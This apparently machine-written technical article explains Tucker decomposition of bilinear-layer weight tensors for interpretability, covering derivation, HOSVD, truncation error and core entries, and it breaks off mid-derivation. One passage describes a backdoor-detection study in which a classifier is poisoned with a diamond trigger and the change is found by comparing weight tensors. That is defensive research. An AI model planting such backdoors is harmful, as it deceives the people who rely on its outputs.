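# Tucker decomposition of bilinear layer weights as an interpretability method

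## What is a bilinear layer, and why can its weights be read as a tensor?

Tucker decomposition of bilinear layer weights is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The method uses the parameters of one component, the bilinear layer, to work out what that component has learned. Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The coefficients of those products form a three-way array of numbers, or tensor, with one axis for the outputs and two for the inputs. Tucker decomposition rewrites this tensor as a set of output directions, a set of input directions and a smaller core tensor. Each entry of the core tensor gives how strongly one pair of input directions drives one output direction.

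The method requires a layer that has such a tensor, and most layers in use don't have one.

### Why an ordinary layer resists reading

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) estimates that MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters, so an account of a language model that omits them misses most of the model.

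An ordinary MLP layer takes a vector x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W, which gives one number for each hidden unit, or neuron. It then passes each of those numbers separately through a fixed curve σ, the activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix P:

y = P σ(Wx)

A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

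Without σ, the layer would be easy to interpret. It would compute y = PWx, and the entry of PW in row o and column i would give the effect of input i on output o for every x. With a ReLU, a hidden unit passes on the effect of input i only when the unit is active, which depends on all the inputs together. For example, if a unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) and x₂ and x₃ are both 0, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the unit's value by 1. If x₃ is 2 instead, the same change has no effect, but if x₂ is also 2, it raises the value by 1 again. So we can't describe how x₁ and x₃ interact without fixing x₂, and in a real layer we would have to fix hundreds of other inputs as well.

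Sharkey writes the ReLU layer as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x) is a vector of ones and zeros that records which units are active. All the nonlinearity is in m(x), but the only general way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x and see which units come out positive, which doesn't explain what the layer will do. Smoother activation functions do not help. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, observe that activation functions typically create interactions of all orders between inputs (pairs, triples and upwards), and that they also tie the analysis to individual neurons, because one can no longer freely replace the neurons with linear combinations of them.

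### Dropping the activation function

Many current language models use a variant of the MLP layer that Yann Dauphin and colleagues introduced in 2016, the gated linear unit or GLU. It has two input matrices, W and V, and multiplies their outputs together:

y = P((Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx))

The branch with the activation function works as a gate on the other branch. Different choices of σ give different members of the family: a sigmoid gives the original GLU, a ReLU gives ReGLU, and a smooth curve named Swish gives SwiGLU. One member has no activation function at all:

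y = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

This is the bilinear layer. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) traces it to the same paper by Dauphin and colleagues, who credited Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton's 2007 work.

The layer is called bilinear because it is linear in each branch's input when the other branch is held fixed. But both branches receive the same x, so the layer is quadratic in x. Doubling x multiplies the output by four, and reversing the sign of x leaves it unchanged. A network of such layers is therefore nonlinear, which it must be to compute anything a single matrix could not.

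Shazeer wanted to improve language models, while Sharkey's note proposed the bilinear layer for interpretability. Sharkey's argument again uses m(x), the vector that modifies Vx. In a bilinear layer, m(x) is Wx, a linear function of the input, so one can know this function from the weights without running the model. Sharkey also ranks layers by how nonlinear they are. In a linear layer the inputs do not interact, and in a ReLU layer they interact all at once, in a way that does not break up into a sum. Bilinear layers fall in between because every output is a sum of pairwise interactions, so one can study each pair separately and add up the results. The note contains no experiments, and Sharkey labels the part on how layers construct features as speculative, but the pairwise decomposition follows from the algebra alone.

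### Building the weight tensor

Start with one hidden unit, number h. Let wₕ and vₕ be the rows of W and V that belong to it. The unit computes the product of two numbers, wₕᵀx and vₕᵀx. Since a single number equals its own transpose, the first can be turned round, and the product becomes

(wₕᵀx)(vₕᵀx) = xᵀ(wₕvₕᵀ)x

The middle term, wₕvₕᵀ, is a square matrix with one row and one column per input. Its entry in row i and column j is wₕᵢvₕⱼ, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ.

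For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and weight vectors wₕ = (1, 2) and vₕ = (3, 1). It computes (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂), which expands to 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂². The matrix wₕvₕᵀ has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Its diagonal entries, 3 and 2, are the coefficients of x₁² and x₂², and its off-diagonal entries, 1 and 6, add up to 7, the coefficient of x₁x₂.

An output of the whole layer is a weighted sum of hidden units, with the weights in P. For output o:

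yₒ = Σₕ Pₒₕ xᵀ(wₕvₕᵀ)x = xᵀ(Σₕ Pₒₕ wₕvₕᵀ)x

The bracket on the right is again a matrix over pairs of inputs. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), which turned Sharkey's proposal into a working method, calls it the interaction matrix of output o. Stacking the interaction matrices of all the outputs gives a three-way array whose entry at (o, i, j) is Σₕ Pₒₕwₕᵢvₕⱼ. This array is the weight tensor, up to a correction described below. Multiplying each entry by xᵢxⱼ and summing over i and j gives the layer's outputs. The derivation is exact and uses no data.

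Sharkey's tensor leaves P out, so its first axis runs over hidden units. Pearce and colleagues usually multiply P in, as does the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026). Multiplying P in suits interpretability better because it sums over the hidden units, so the resulting tensor does not depend on their order or on whether training spread one computation over several of them.

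An interaction matrix can also describe a combination of outputs. For any direction u in the output space, the output's component along u is xᵀQx, where Q is the sum of the interaction matrices, each weighted by the corresponding entry uₒ. In a classifier with one output for "true" and one for "false", the interesting quantity is the difference between the two, and its interaction matrix is the "true" matrix minus the "false" matrix. Pearce and colleagues analyse each Q through its eigenvectors, which is an alternative to the Tucker approach.

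The tensor has far more entries than the layer has weights. In one of that paper's language models, each bilinear layer has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units, which gives it about 3.1 million weights. Its tensor has 512³ entries, or about 134 million. Each entry can be computed from a formula, but there are too many to interpret by reading them directly.

### The part of the tensor with no function

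In the small example above, the off-diagonal entries of the matrix were 1 and 6. Only their sum, 7, affects the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product. Swapping wₕ and vₕ would swap these two entries without changing the function the layer computes.

Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part N = ½(M − Mᵀ). Because xᵀNx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀNᵀx. Since Nᵀ = −N, that transpose is also −xᵀNx. So xᵀNx is zero, and the antisymmetric part adds nothing to the output for any x.

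Large entries in the raw interaction matrix can cancel each other out, so they don't always indicate an interaction between inputs. Suppose one hidden unit computes x₁ times x₂, another computes x₂ times x₁, and an output subtracts the second from the first. The matrix for that output has a 1 and a −1 off the diagonal, which looks like a strong interaction between the two inputs, but the output is zero for every input.

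The remedy is to average each entry with its mirror image:

Bₒᵢⱼ = ½ Σₕ Pₒₕ(wₕᵢvₕⱼ + wₕⱼvₕᵢ)

This symmetrised array is the weight tensor B. In the example, its off-diagonal entries are both 3.5. When i and j differ, the product xᵢxⱼ enters the output with weight 2Bₒᵢⱼ, while a square xᵢ² enters with weight Bₒᵢᵢ, so a diagonal and an off-diagonal entry of the same size have different effects. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetrisation after training, which leaves the network's function unchanged.

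Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a classical theorem on polynomials to show that symmetrised tensors correspond one to one with the functions they compute. Two bilinear layers therefore agree on every input exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal, even if their W, V and P differ. Layers that compute the same function can still have different raw tensors, as exchanging wₕ and vₕ showed. This is a good reason to factor B rather than the raw tensor, whose factors would partly describe components that don't affect the output.

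### Biases

So far the layer has only quadratic terms. It can respond to pairs of inputs (and to an input paired with itself), but it cannot respond in proportion to a single input, and it cannot add a constant. Biases change that. With bias vectors b and c on the two branches, the hidden units compute

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) + c ⊙ (Wx) + b ⊙ (Vx) + b ⊙ c

The first term is the quadratic one from before, the middle two are linear in x, and the last is constant. A bias here also adds a linear map, whereas in an ordinary layer it only shifts the input to the activation function.

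Biases can be absorbed into the weights by appending a constant 1 to the input, so that x becomes (1, x), and appending b to W and c to V as an extra column. The result is a bilinear layer without biases on a longer input, and each interaction matrix gains one row and one column. The corner entry is the constant term. The other entries of the new row and column each hold half of a linear coefficient, because symmetrisation splits that coefficient between the row and the column.

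Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and found that this did not harm performance. Their exception is a toy task in which a network must decide whether an image of a digit is similar enough to a hidden target image. This decision needs a threshold, which is a constant term, and networks without biases learned quadratic substitutes that generalised badly. They also warn that networks with biases often learn quadratic workarounds instead of using the linear and constant terms available to them.

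### Which models qualify, and at what cost

The derivation works for any bilinear layer, regardless of the rest of the network. Pearce and colleagues, for example, replace only the MLP layers in their language models and keep the rest of the transformer. The derivation fails if the layer has a nonlinear activation function, and Tarasov and colleagues state that a gated layer of this kind has no such tensor. Its three weight matrices can still be stacked into a three-way array, but the first axis only numbers the matrices, and the array doesn't correspond to anything the layer computes. Gated layers with an activation function are still the default in deployed language models, so the method does not apply to those models as they stand. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

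At moderate scale, a developer seems to give up very little by training a bilinear model instead. Shazeer trained otherwise identical transformers with different MLP layers, matched for parameters and computation, to fill in missing text. On held-out text, the ReLU model reached a log-perplexity of 1.677, the bilinear model 1.648 and the SwiGLU model 1.636 (lower is better). Repeats of shorter runs differed by about 0.01 or less, so the bilinear model's advantage over ReLU is too large to be noise, but its deficit against SwiGLU is about the same size as the noise.

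Pearce and colleagues ran a similar comparison on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with a six-layer model of roughly 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model, 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU. SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes to reach the bilinear model's final loss. At equal training time the difference nearly disappeared, with 1.337 for bilinear and ReGLU and 1.336 for SwiGLU. The equal-time result depends on how fast the software runs each kind of layer, and they acknowledge that better-optimised code could change it.

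The results for images are slightly less favourable. Dooms and colleagues trained stacks of one to four bilinear layers to recognise house numbers in photographs (the SVHN dataset) and reached accuracies from 83.8% to 86.5%, against 85.7% to 88.0% for ReLU networks of the same depths. The bilinear networks were around two percentage points less accurate at every depth. Unlike the ReLU networks, they also did not always benefit from additional epochs, which would be a disadvantage where data are scarce.

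Researchers may also be able to convert an existing model to use bilinear layers. The Swish function in a SwiGLU layer is x · sigmoid(βx), where β is usually 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so Swish becomes x/2 and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues took TinyLlama-1.1B, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens (word fragments), and lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens of further training. They then trained it on another 280 million tokens with β at zero. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control model given the same further training with β unchanged, which means its perplexity was about 5% higher. This difference is noticeable, but it was still shrinking when training ended. The conversion also used only about 0.01% as many tokens as the original training, ran on a single graphics processor, and followed the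 only schedule the team tried.

Tarasov and colleagues write that obtaining a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. The TinyLlama experiment is evidence against this, at least at that size. However, the tensor obtained by conversion describes the converted model, and nobody has shown that this model reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the original.

All these comparisons use models with at most about a billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think the evidence for parity is mounting, but they acknowledge that bilinear models may perform worse than standard ones. Even then, they argue, bilinear models would be worth having as test beds for interpretability research.

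### Features, and reading without data

Each entry of B involves one output coordinate, o, and two input coordinates, i and j. In a classifier that works directly from pixels, input i might be a pixel, which a person can interpret. Inside a language model, the coordinates usually mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers look for features instead. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations that represents something a person can name and that the network uses, such as "this word is a negation". Networks appear to fit in more features than they have neurons by using directions that are not at right angles to one another.

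The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network trained on a large sample of a model's activations. It learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAEs of Pearce and colleagues generally had four times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and used 30 of them for any one activation. This activation-based method identifies which features are present when the network processes text, but not how a layer makes one feature out of others.

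The weight tensor can supply that missing part. Suppose an input is a sum of features, x = Σₚ aₚdₚ, where dₚ is the direction of feature p and aₚ its strength. Put this into the formula for output o and it becomes

yₒ = Σₚ Σ_q aₚa_q (dₚᵀBₒd_q)

where Bₒ is the interaction matrix of output o. Sharkey derives this for his version of the tensor. The number in brackets depends on the weights and on the two directions, and on nothing else about the input. It says how strongly features p and q together drive the output, in any text in which they occur.

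Weight-only analysis is appealing because it computes its results from the trained weights without running the network, whereas an activation-based method can only find behaviour that its dataset triggers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this difference with a backdoor. They trained a bilinear classifier on the house-number images, then continued training with a small black diamond stamped on 10% of the images and those images labelled 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared the network's checkpoints from before and after the attack using several methods, scoring each method by the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, so this method barely detected the change. Comparing symmetrised weight tensors, under an assumed Gaussian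 distribution of inputs, gave 0.24, and comparing only the interaction matrices for the digit 9 gave 0.43. A plain comparison of the weight matrices gave 0.15.

The result is encouraging because it shows that one can detect a change in the weights without the data that would trigger it. But it required a clean checkpoint for comparison, which made the task easier than finding the diamond from the poisoned network alone.

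In practice, interpreting the weights still tends to require data. The formula above holds for every set of directions, including random ones, so it can't be used to identify which directions are features. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they can use the output classes as directions in a shallow classifier, but in deeper models they depend on SAEs, which in turn depend on a dataset. An analysis that uses only the weights would have to get the directions from the tensor itself. Sharkey's note had already listed one way to try this, which is to apply a higher-order singular value decomposition (the standard way to compute a Tucker decomposition) and study the tensor's largest components.

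## How is the weight tensor factored into factor matrices and a core?

Tucker decomposition comes from psychology. In *Some Mathematical Notes on Three-Mode Factor Analysis*, Tucker (1966) analysed data in which each number has three labels, such as a test score labelled by person, test and occasion. He wanted to account for all the data with a few idealised people, tests and occasions. He called each set of labels a mode, and he called the small array that relates the idealised categories the "core matrix".

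De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition*, reworked Tucker's model as a generalisation of the singular value decomposition (SVD) from matrices to tensors, called the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD). The SVD finds perpendicular unit directions in the space of a matrix's columns, called left singular vectors. It ranks them by how much of the matrix's squared size (the sum of its squared entries) lies along each one, which equals the square of that direction's singular value. Much of the notation in use today follows a 2009 survey by Tamara Kolda and Brett Bader, *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*.

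### The decomposition and its ranks

The weight tensor B has three modes: the output, the first input and the second input. A Tucker decomposition writes each of its entries as

B(o, i, j) = Σ G(a, b, c) A(o, a) C(i, b) C(j, c)

where the sum runs over a, b and c. Each column of the factor matrix A is a direction in the output space, and each column of C is a direction in the input space. The core tensor G has one entry for every combination of an output direction a with two input directions b and c. In Tucker's general model each mode has a factor matrix of its own. For a bilinear layer the two input modes can share C, for a reason given below.

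We can use this formula to compute the layer's output in three steps. Multiplying the input by Cᵀ gives the latent coordinates z = Cᵀx, one for each column of C. For each output direction a, we then compute Σ G(a, b, c) z_b z_c, the sum of the products of latent coordinates weighted by the core. Multiplying the vector of these sums by A gives y.

Papers often shorten the decomposition to B = G ×₁ A ×₂ C ×₃ C. The symbol ×ₙ is the mode product, which multiplies each vector along mode n of a tensor by a matrix. Products along different modes can be applied in any order.

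The next step is to flatten the tensor into a matrix so that matrix methods apply. The unfolding of B along a mode has one row for each index of that mode and one column for each combination of the other two indices. In the output unfolding, for example, each row is one output's interaction matrix, flattened. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this unfolding has 512 rows and 262,144 columns.

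The rank of each unfolding is the number of independent directions that the tensor uses in the corresponding mode. The three ranks form the multilinear rank, and Tarasov and colleagues note that they are the smallest numbers of directions with which a Tucker decomposition is exact. The three ranks can differ, unlike the row and column ranks of a matrix. Tucker showed that none of them can exceed the product of the other two, so a layer that uses only one input direction can produce only one output direction.

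The structure of a bilinear layer sets two further limits on the ranks. The output rank is at most the rank of P, because every output is a combination of P's columns. The input rank is at most twice the number of hidden units, because each unit depends on the input only through the directions wₕ and vₕ. Neither limit reduces the ranks much in a language model, where hidden units usually outnumber input coordinates. Trained weights are also noisy, so an exact decomposition will probably need about as many directions as the layer has coordinates. A smaller core is then an approximation whose accuracy we need to check.

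### HOSVD step by step

HOSVD computes the factors one mode at a time. For a bilinear layer, first take the output unfolding of B, compute its SVD, and make the leading left singular vectors the columns of A. Do the same with an input unfolding to get C. Then project the tensor onto these directions to get the core:

G(a, b, c) = Σ A(o, a) C(i, b) C(j, c) B(o, i, j)

where the sum now runs over o, i and j. No iteration is involved. The columns of A and C are orthonormal, which means that they are perpendicular and have length one. Fahrbach and Ghadiri (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for the Approximation Guarantee of Higher-Order Singular Value Decomposition*, give the standard result that for fixed orthonormal factors this projection is the best possible core, the one with the smallest squared error. Pearce and colleagues use the name HOSVD for a simpler procedure that applies the SVD to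 the output unfolding only.

The two input modes share a factor matrix because B is symmetric in its input indices, so B(o, i, j) = B(o, j, i). The unfoldings along the two input modes therefore have the same columns, possibly in a different order, and column order doesn't affect the left singular vectors. De Lathauwer and colleagues prove more generally that if exchanging two indices leaves a tensor unchanged, its HOSVD has equal factors for those two modes and the core has the same symmetry. So G(a, b, c) = G(a, c, b), and the core slice for each output direction is a small symmetric interaction matrix. In practice it's best to compute C once and use it twice, because two separate SVD runs may return the same direction with opposite signs.

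If we keep every direction with a nonzero singular value, the decomposition is exact and the core has two properties that De Lathauwer and colleagues use to define HOSVD. First, the slices of the core along any one mode are mutually orthogonal, meaning that the entrywise products of two different slices sum to zero. Second, the slices are ordered from largest to smallest, where the size of each slice (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the corresponding singular value. The core has the same size as B because changing to perpendicular coordinates preserves lengths.

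These properties are weaker than those of the matrix SVD, where the core is diagonal and each left direction pairs with a single right direction. A tensor's core usually has nonzero entries throughout. De Lathauwer and colleagues explain this by counting free parameters, and their argument carries over to bilinear layers. With three inputs and three outputs, B has 18 independent entries. A diagonal core has 3 free parameters, and rotating the inputs and the outputs adds 3 each, for a total of 9. A diagonal core can therefore reproduce B only in special cases.

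### Computing the factors without building the tensor

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, B has 4,096³ entries, or about 69 billion. At four bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes. The layer's own weight matrices are far smaller, and the factors can be computed directly from them.

The calculation uses the Gram matrix of an unfolding, which contains the inner product of every pair of the unfolding's rows. The eigenvectors of the Gram matrix are the left singular vectors of the unfolding, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Tucker's first method used these matrices, although in 1966 he considered a 300 × 300 one too large to solve.

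Start with the output mode. Hidden unit h contributes the symmetric matrix Sₕ = ½(wₕvₕᵀ + vₕwₕᵀ), and the interaction matrix of output o is the sum of these matrices weighted by Pₒₕ. The inner product of two outputs' interaction matrices is therefore a weighted sum of inner products between hidden units. Let K(h, k) be the inner product of Sₕ and Sₖ. For two matrices of the form pqᵀ and rtᵀ, the inner product is (p·r)(q·t). Expanding K(h, k) with this rule gives four terms that are equal in pairs:

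K(h, k) = ½[(wₕ·wₖ)(vₕ·vₖ) + (wₕ·vₖ)(vₕ·wₖ)]

The dot products are the entries of WWᵀ, VVᵀ, WVᵀ and VWᵀ, so for all hidden units at once

K = ½[(WWᵀ) ⊙ (VVᵀ) + (WVᵀ) ⊙ (VWᵀ)]

The output-mode Gram matrix is P K Pᵀ, and its leading eigenvectors are the columns of A.

For the input mode, the Gram matrix M is the sum over outputs of each interaction matrix multiplied by itself. Write L for PᵀP, whose entry L(h, k) says how far hidden units h and k feed the same outputs. Then M is the sum of L(h, k) SₕSₖ over all pairs of hidden units. Each product SₕSₖ expands into four terms, such as ¼ wₕ(vₕ·vₖ)wₖᵀ, and collecting them gives

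M = ¼[Wᵀ(L ⊙ VVᵀ)W + Wᵀ(L ⊙ VWᵀ)V + Vᵀ(L ⊙ WVᵀ)W + Vᵀ(L ⊙ WWᵀ)V]

The leading eigenvectors of M are the columns of C.

The core needs no large array either. Project the weights first, with P̃ = AᵀP, W̃ = WC and Ṽ = VC, and then

G(a, b, c) = ½ Σₕ P̃(a, h)[W̃(h, b)Ṽ(h, c) + W̃(h, c)Ṽ(h, b)]

This is the formula for B with smaller matrices, so the core is the weight tensor of a smaller bilinear layer. That layer has the same hidden units, but its inputs are latent coordinates and its outputs are output directions. If the original layer has biases, the same formulas work once W and V include the extra column for the constant input.

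If the layer with 4,096 inputs has 16,384 hidden units, the largest array in the calculation is K, or L, with about 268 million entries. A product such as WWᵀ then takes roughly a trillion multiplications, which is routine for a modern graphics processor. With 100 directions for each mode, the core has a million entries, but only 505,000 are distinct because of symmetry.

Computing with Gram matrices loses precision. De Lathauwer and colleagues point out that an SVD of the unfolding is more reliable than Tucker's eigenvector procedure, especially when the largest and smallest singular values are far apart. The Gram matrix's eigenvalues are the squares of the unfolding's singular values, so in 32-bit arithmetic rounding error obscures any singular value below a few ten-thousandths of the largest. This makes little difference to the leading directions, but 64-bit arithmetic is safer for checking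 whether a small singular value is really zero.

### A layer with three inputs

Take a layer with inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and two hidden units, which compute (x₁ + x₂)x₃ and (x₁ + x₂)². The matrix P is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, so the outputs are

y₁ = 3(x₁ + x₂)x₃ and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²

The weight vectors are w₁ = (1, 1, 0) and v₁ = (0, 0, 1) for the first unit, and w₂ = v₂ = (1, 1, 0) for the second. The interaction matrix of y₁ has 1.5 in the four positions that pair x₁ or x₂ with x₃, and zeros elsewhere. The interaction matrix of y₂ has 1 in the four positions that involve only x₁ and x₂, and zeros elsewhere. The squared entries sum to 4 × 2.25 = 9 for y₁ and 4 for y₂, for a total of 13 across the whole tensor.

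For the output mode, WWᵀ has 2 in every position and VVᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, so their entrywise product is diagonal with entries 2 and 4. The entrywise product of WVᵀ and VWᵀ has a single nonzero entry, a 4 in the bottom right corner. K is half the sum of these two products, which is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Multiplying K by P on both sides gives a diagonal Gram matrix with entries 9 and 4. These entries are the squared singular values of the output mode, and the output directions are y₁ and y₂.

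For the input mode, L is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, and the formula for M gives a matrix with rows (4.25, 4.25, 0), (4.25, 4.25, 0) and (0, 0, 4.5). Its eigenvectors, with their eigenvalues, are

- (1, 1, 0)/√2, with 8.5
- (0, 0, 1), with 4.5
- (1, −1, 0)/√2, with 0

The input has three coordinates, but the layer uses only two directions, and the multilinear rank is (2, 2, 2). The zero corresponds to the difference between x₁ and x₂, which has no effect on either output.

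Keeping the two directions with nonzero eigenvalues gives the latent coordinates s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and x₃. The slice of the core for y₁ has 3/√2, or about 2.12, in its two off-diagonal positions, which pair s with x₃. The slice for y₂ has a single 2 in the position that pairs s with itself. All the other entries are zero. Since the pair s and x₃ occurs twice in the sum, the outputs are

y₁ = 2 × 2.12 × s·x₃ = 3√2 s·x₃ and y₂ = 2s²

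which matches the original layer. The squared entries of the core, 4.5 + 4.5 + 4, again add up to 13. The slices are orthogonal, as HOSVD guarantees, because no position is nonzero in both.

Without symmetrisation, the tensor would have multilinear rank (2, 1, 2), with different factors for the two input modes. The raw interaction matrix of y₁ is 3w₁v₁ᵀ, in which the first input mode contains only the direction (1, 1, 0). Writing the first hidden unit as x₃(x₁ + x₂) would change the ranks to (2, 2, 1), although the layer would compute the same function.

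### What truncation loses

Most uses of the method keep fewer directions than an exact decomposition needs. Suppose we keep only s in the example, since it has the larger input singular value. The core then has one input direction. Because y₁ has no term in s² alone, it becomes zero, even though it has larger weights than y₂, which is unchanged. The squared error is 9 out of 13.

If we also keep only one output direction, the compressed layer outputs zero for every input. HOSVD keeps y₁ for the output mode and s for the input mode, because each has the largest singular value in its mode, but the core entry that relates y₁ to s² is zero. This can happen because HOSVD chooses the directions for each mode separately, without accounting for the core entries that relate them.

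The error still has an upper bound that we can compute in advance. Truncation sets to zero every core entry that lies in at least one dropped slice, so the squared error is the sum of the squares of those entries. The sum of squares within each dropped slice equals one discarded squared singular value. Adding these values over all three modes counts each zeroed entry once for every dropped slice that contains it, up to three times, so the squared error is at most that sum. Tucker had noticed this overlap, and De Lathauwer and colleagues turned it into a formal bound. In a bilinear layer, the two input modes have the same singular values, so the bound is the sum of the discarded squared singular values for the output mode plus twice the sum for one input mode. Keeping only s gives a bound of 0 + 2 × 4.5 = 9, which equals the error found above.

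The error also has a lower bound that holds for any choice of directions. Each unfolding of a compressed tensor has limited rank, and no matrix of that rank is closer to the original unfolding than the original's truncated SVD. The best possible squared error is therefore at least the largest of the three discarded totals. *A Product-Grassmann Tucker Surrogate for Parametric Field Prediction* (2026) gives both this bound and the upper bound. The three totals add up to at most three times the largest, so HOSVD's squared error is at most three times the best possible, and the norm of its error is at most √3 times the best possible. If we keep every output direction, only the two input totals remain and the factor for the norm falls to √2.

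Fahrbach and Ghadiri show that the factor of three can't be improved. Their counterexample is a symmetric tensor, so it's also the weight tensor of a bilinear layer, with outputs x₁² (with a coefficient slightly above 1), x₃² and 2x₂x₃. With two directions allowed per mode, HOSVD drops the input x₂ and the output x₃², because their slices are the smallest. It keeps the output direction for 2x₂x₃, but that output is now zero because x₂ is gone. Only x₁² is left, with a squared error of 3. Dropping x₁ and the output x₁² instead would have preserved the other two outputs, with a squared error just above 1.

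The typical loss may be much smaller than the worst case. In a 3 × 3 × 3 example from De Lathauwer and colleagues, with two directions kept in each mode, HOSVD has an error of 1.0880, while the best possible error is 1.0848. They expect truncation to work well when a large gap separates the singular values kept from those dropped. Tucker similarly advised plotting the values in order and cutting where the curve turns from steep to gentle, though he admitted there was no precise rule for the cut. The three-input example has no large gap, since 4.5 is more than half of 8.5.

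### Improving the factors by alternation

HOSVD is often the starting point of a search for a better approximation. With orthonormal factors, the squared error equals the squared size of B minus that of the core, so the best approximation uses the factors that make the core largest. The usual search method is higher-order orthogonal iteration, which De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle published in the same year as HOSVD. It fixes the factors of two modes, projects the tensor onto them, and takes the leading singular vectors of the result as the new factor of the third mode. It updates each mode in turn this way, then repeats the cycle. No step raises the error, but the search can stop before it reaches the best approximation. Fahrbach and Ghadiri prove that in the worst case its squared error, like that of HOSVD, is three times the smallest possible.

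For bilinear layers, alternation can also give the two input modes different factors, so the approximation is no longer symmetric and the modes no longer share a single set of latent coordinates. In the three-input example, suppose we keep both outputs and one input direction, and start from s in both input modes, where the squared error is 9. With s fixed in the second input mode, the best direction for the first is x₃, because the pair s and x₃ contributes 4.5 to the core and the pair s and s only 4. The error drops to 8.5, and further steps change nothing. Sequentially truncated HOSVD, a faster variant that projects the tensor after computing each factor, gives the same result. Using the new direction in both modes at once doesn't help either, because the update then alternates between s and x₃.

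A search that keeps C shared has to treat it as one unknown, for example by gradient descent from a point slightly away from s. Here it reaches a squared error of 7.21, the lowest possible with one input direction. It finds the mixture z = 0.80s + 0.60x₃ (or the same with a minus sign), and the compressed layer computes y₁ ≈ 2.03z² and y₂ ≈ 1.29z². These formulas fit the tensor better than HOSVD's but describe the layer poorly. In them, y₁ responds to s even when x₃ is zero and y₂ depends on x₃, neither of which is true of the original layer. Keeping only s gives a larger error but describes y₂ correctly. So for interpretation, a lower error at a fixed number of directions isn't always an improvement, and adding x₃ as a second direction is a better use of effort than refining the first.

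## What does an entry of the core tensor mean?

Write tₐ for the component of the layer's output along column a of A. With an exact decomposition and orthonormal factors, the core gives it as a sum of products of latent coordinates:

tₐ = Σ G(a, b, c) z_b z_c

where the sum runs over b and c. Because the core is symmetric in b and c, the two terms for each pair of different coordinates are equal, and collecting them gives

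tₐ = Σ_b G(a, b, b) z_b² + 2 Σ_{b<c} G(a, b, c) z_b z_c

A diagonal entry, G(a, b, b), is the coefficient of the square of coordinate b. An off-diagonal entry, G(a, b, c), is half the coefficient of the product of coordinates b and c. Truncating an HOSVD removes terms from this sum but doesn't change the coefficients of the terms that remain.

### Squares, products and signs

The difference between diagonal and off-diagonal entries is easiest to see when the coordinates have names. *Weight-based Decomposition*, by Pearce and colleagues, uses tokens as the coordinates for a one-layer transformer language model. A diagonal entry pairs the current token with itself, so it contributes to the model's bigrams, which predict the next token from the current one alone. An off-diagonal entry can pair the current token with information about an earlier one from an attention head, so it contributes to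 predictions that depend on both tokens. When the predicted token was a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head paired a verb such as "say" or "whisper" with a comma or colon.

Whether an off-diagonal entry affects the output more than a diagonal entry of the same size depends on the inputs. If z_b and z_c are both 1, an off-diagonal entry of size g adds 2g to the output, while a diagonal entry of size g adds g. But an input with two coordinates at 1 is longer than an input with one. Among inputs of length 1, the off-diagonal entry adds the most when z_b and z_c are both 1/√2, and it then adds g, the same as the diagonal entry adds when its coordinate is 1.

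A positive diagonal entry raises tₐ whether z_b is positive or negative, because z_b is squared. A positive off-diagonal entry raises tₐ when the two coordinates have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ.

The sign of a factor column is arbitrary, however, so the signs in the core depend on which one we choose. If we negate column b of C, z_b changes sign, and every off-diagonal entry that involves b must also change sign to keep the output the same. The diagonal entry G(a, b, b) keeps its sign because z_b occurs twice in its term. In the three-input layer from the previous section, replacing s with −s changes the core entry for s and x₃ from 2.12 to −2.12 but leaves the entry for s² at 2. Negating a column of A changes the sign of every entry in the corresponding slice, including the diagonal. Saying that two coordinates "interact negatively" is therefore meaningless until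 we fix the signs of all three directions. Pearce and colleagues had the same problem with eigenvectors, and chose the sign that made an eigenvector's positive part resemble the images that activated it most.

### Interaction as a second derivative

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear Decomposition*, describe an entry of an interaction matrix as how strongly the features of its row and column interact. Calculus makes this precise. The sensitivity of tₐ to one latent coordinate is

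∂tₐ/∂z_b = 2 Σ_c G(a, b, c) z_c

which depends on the input. Differentiating again gives

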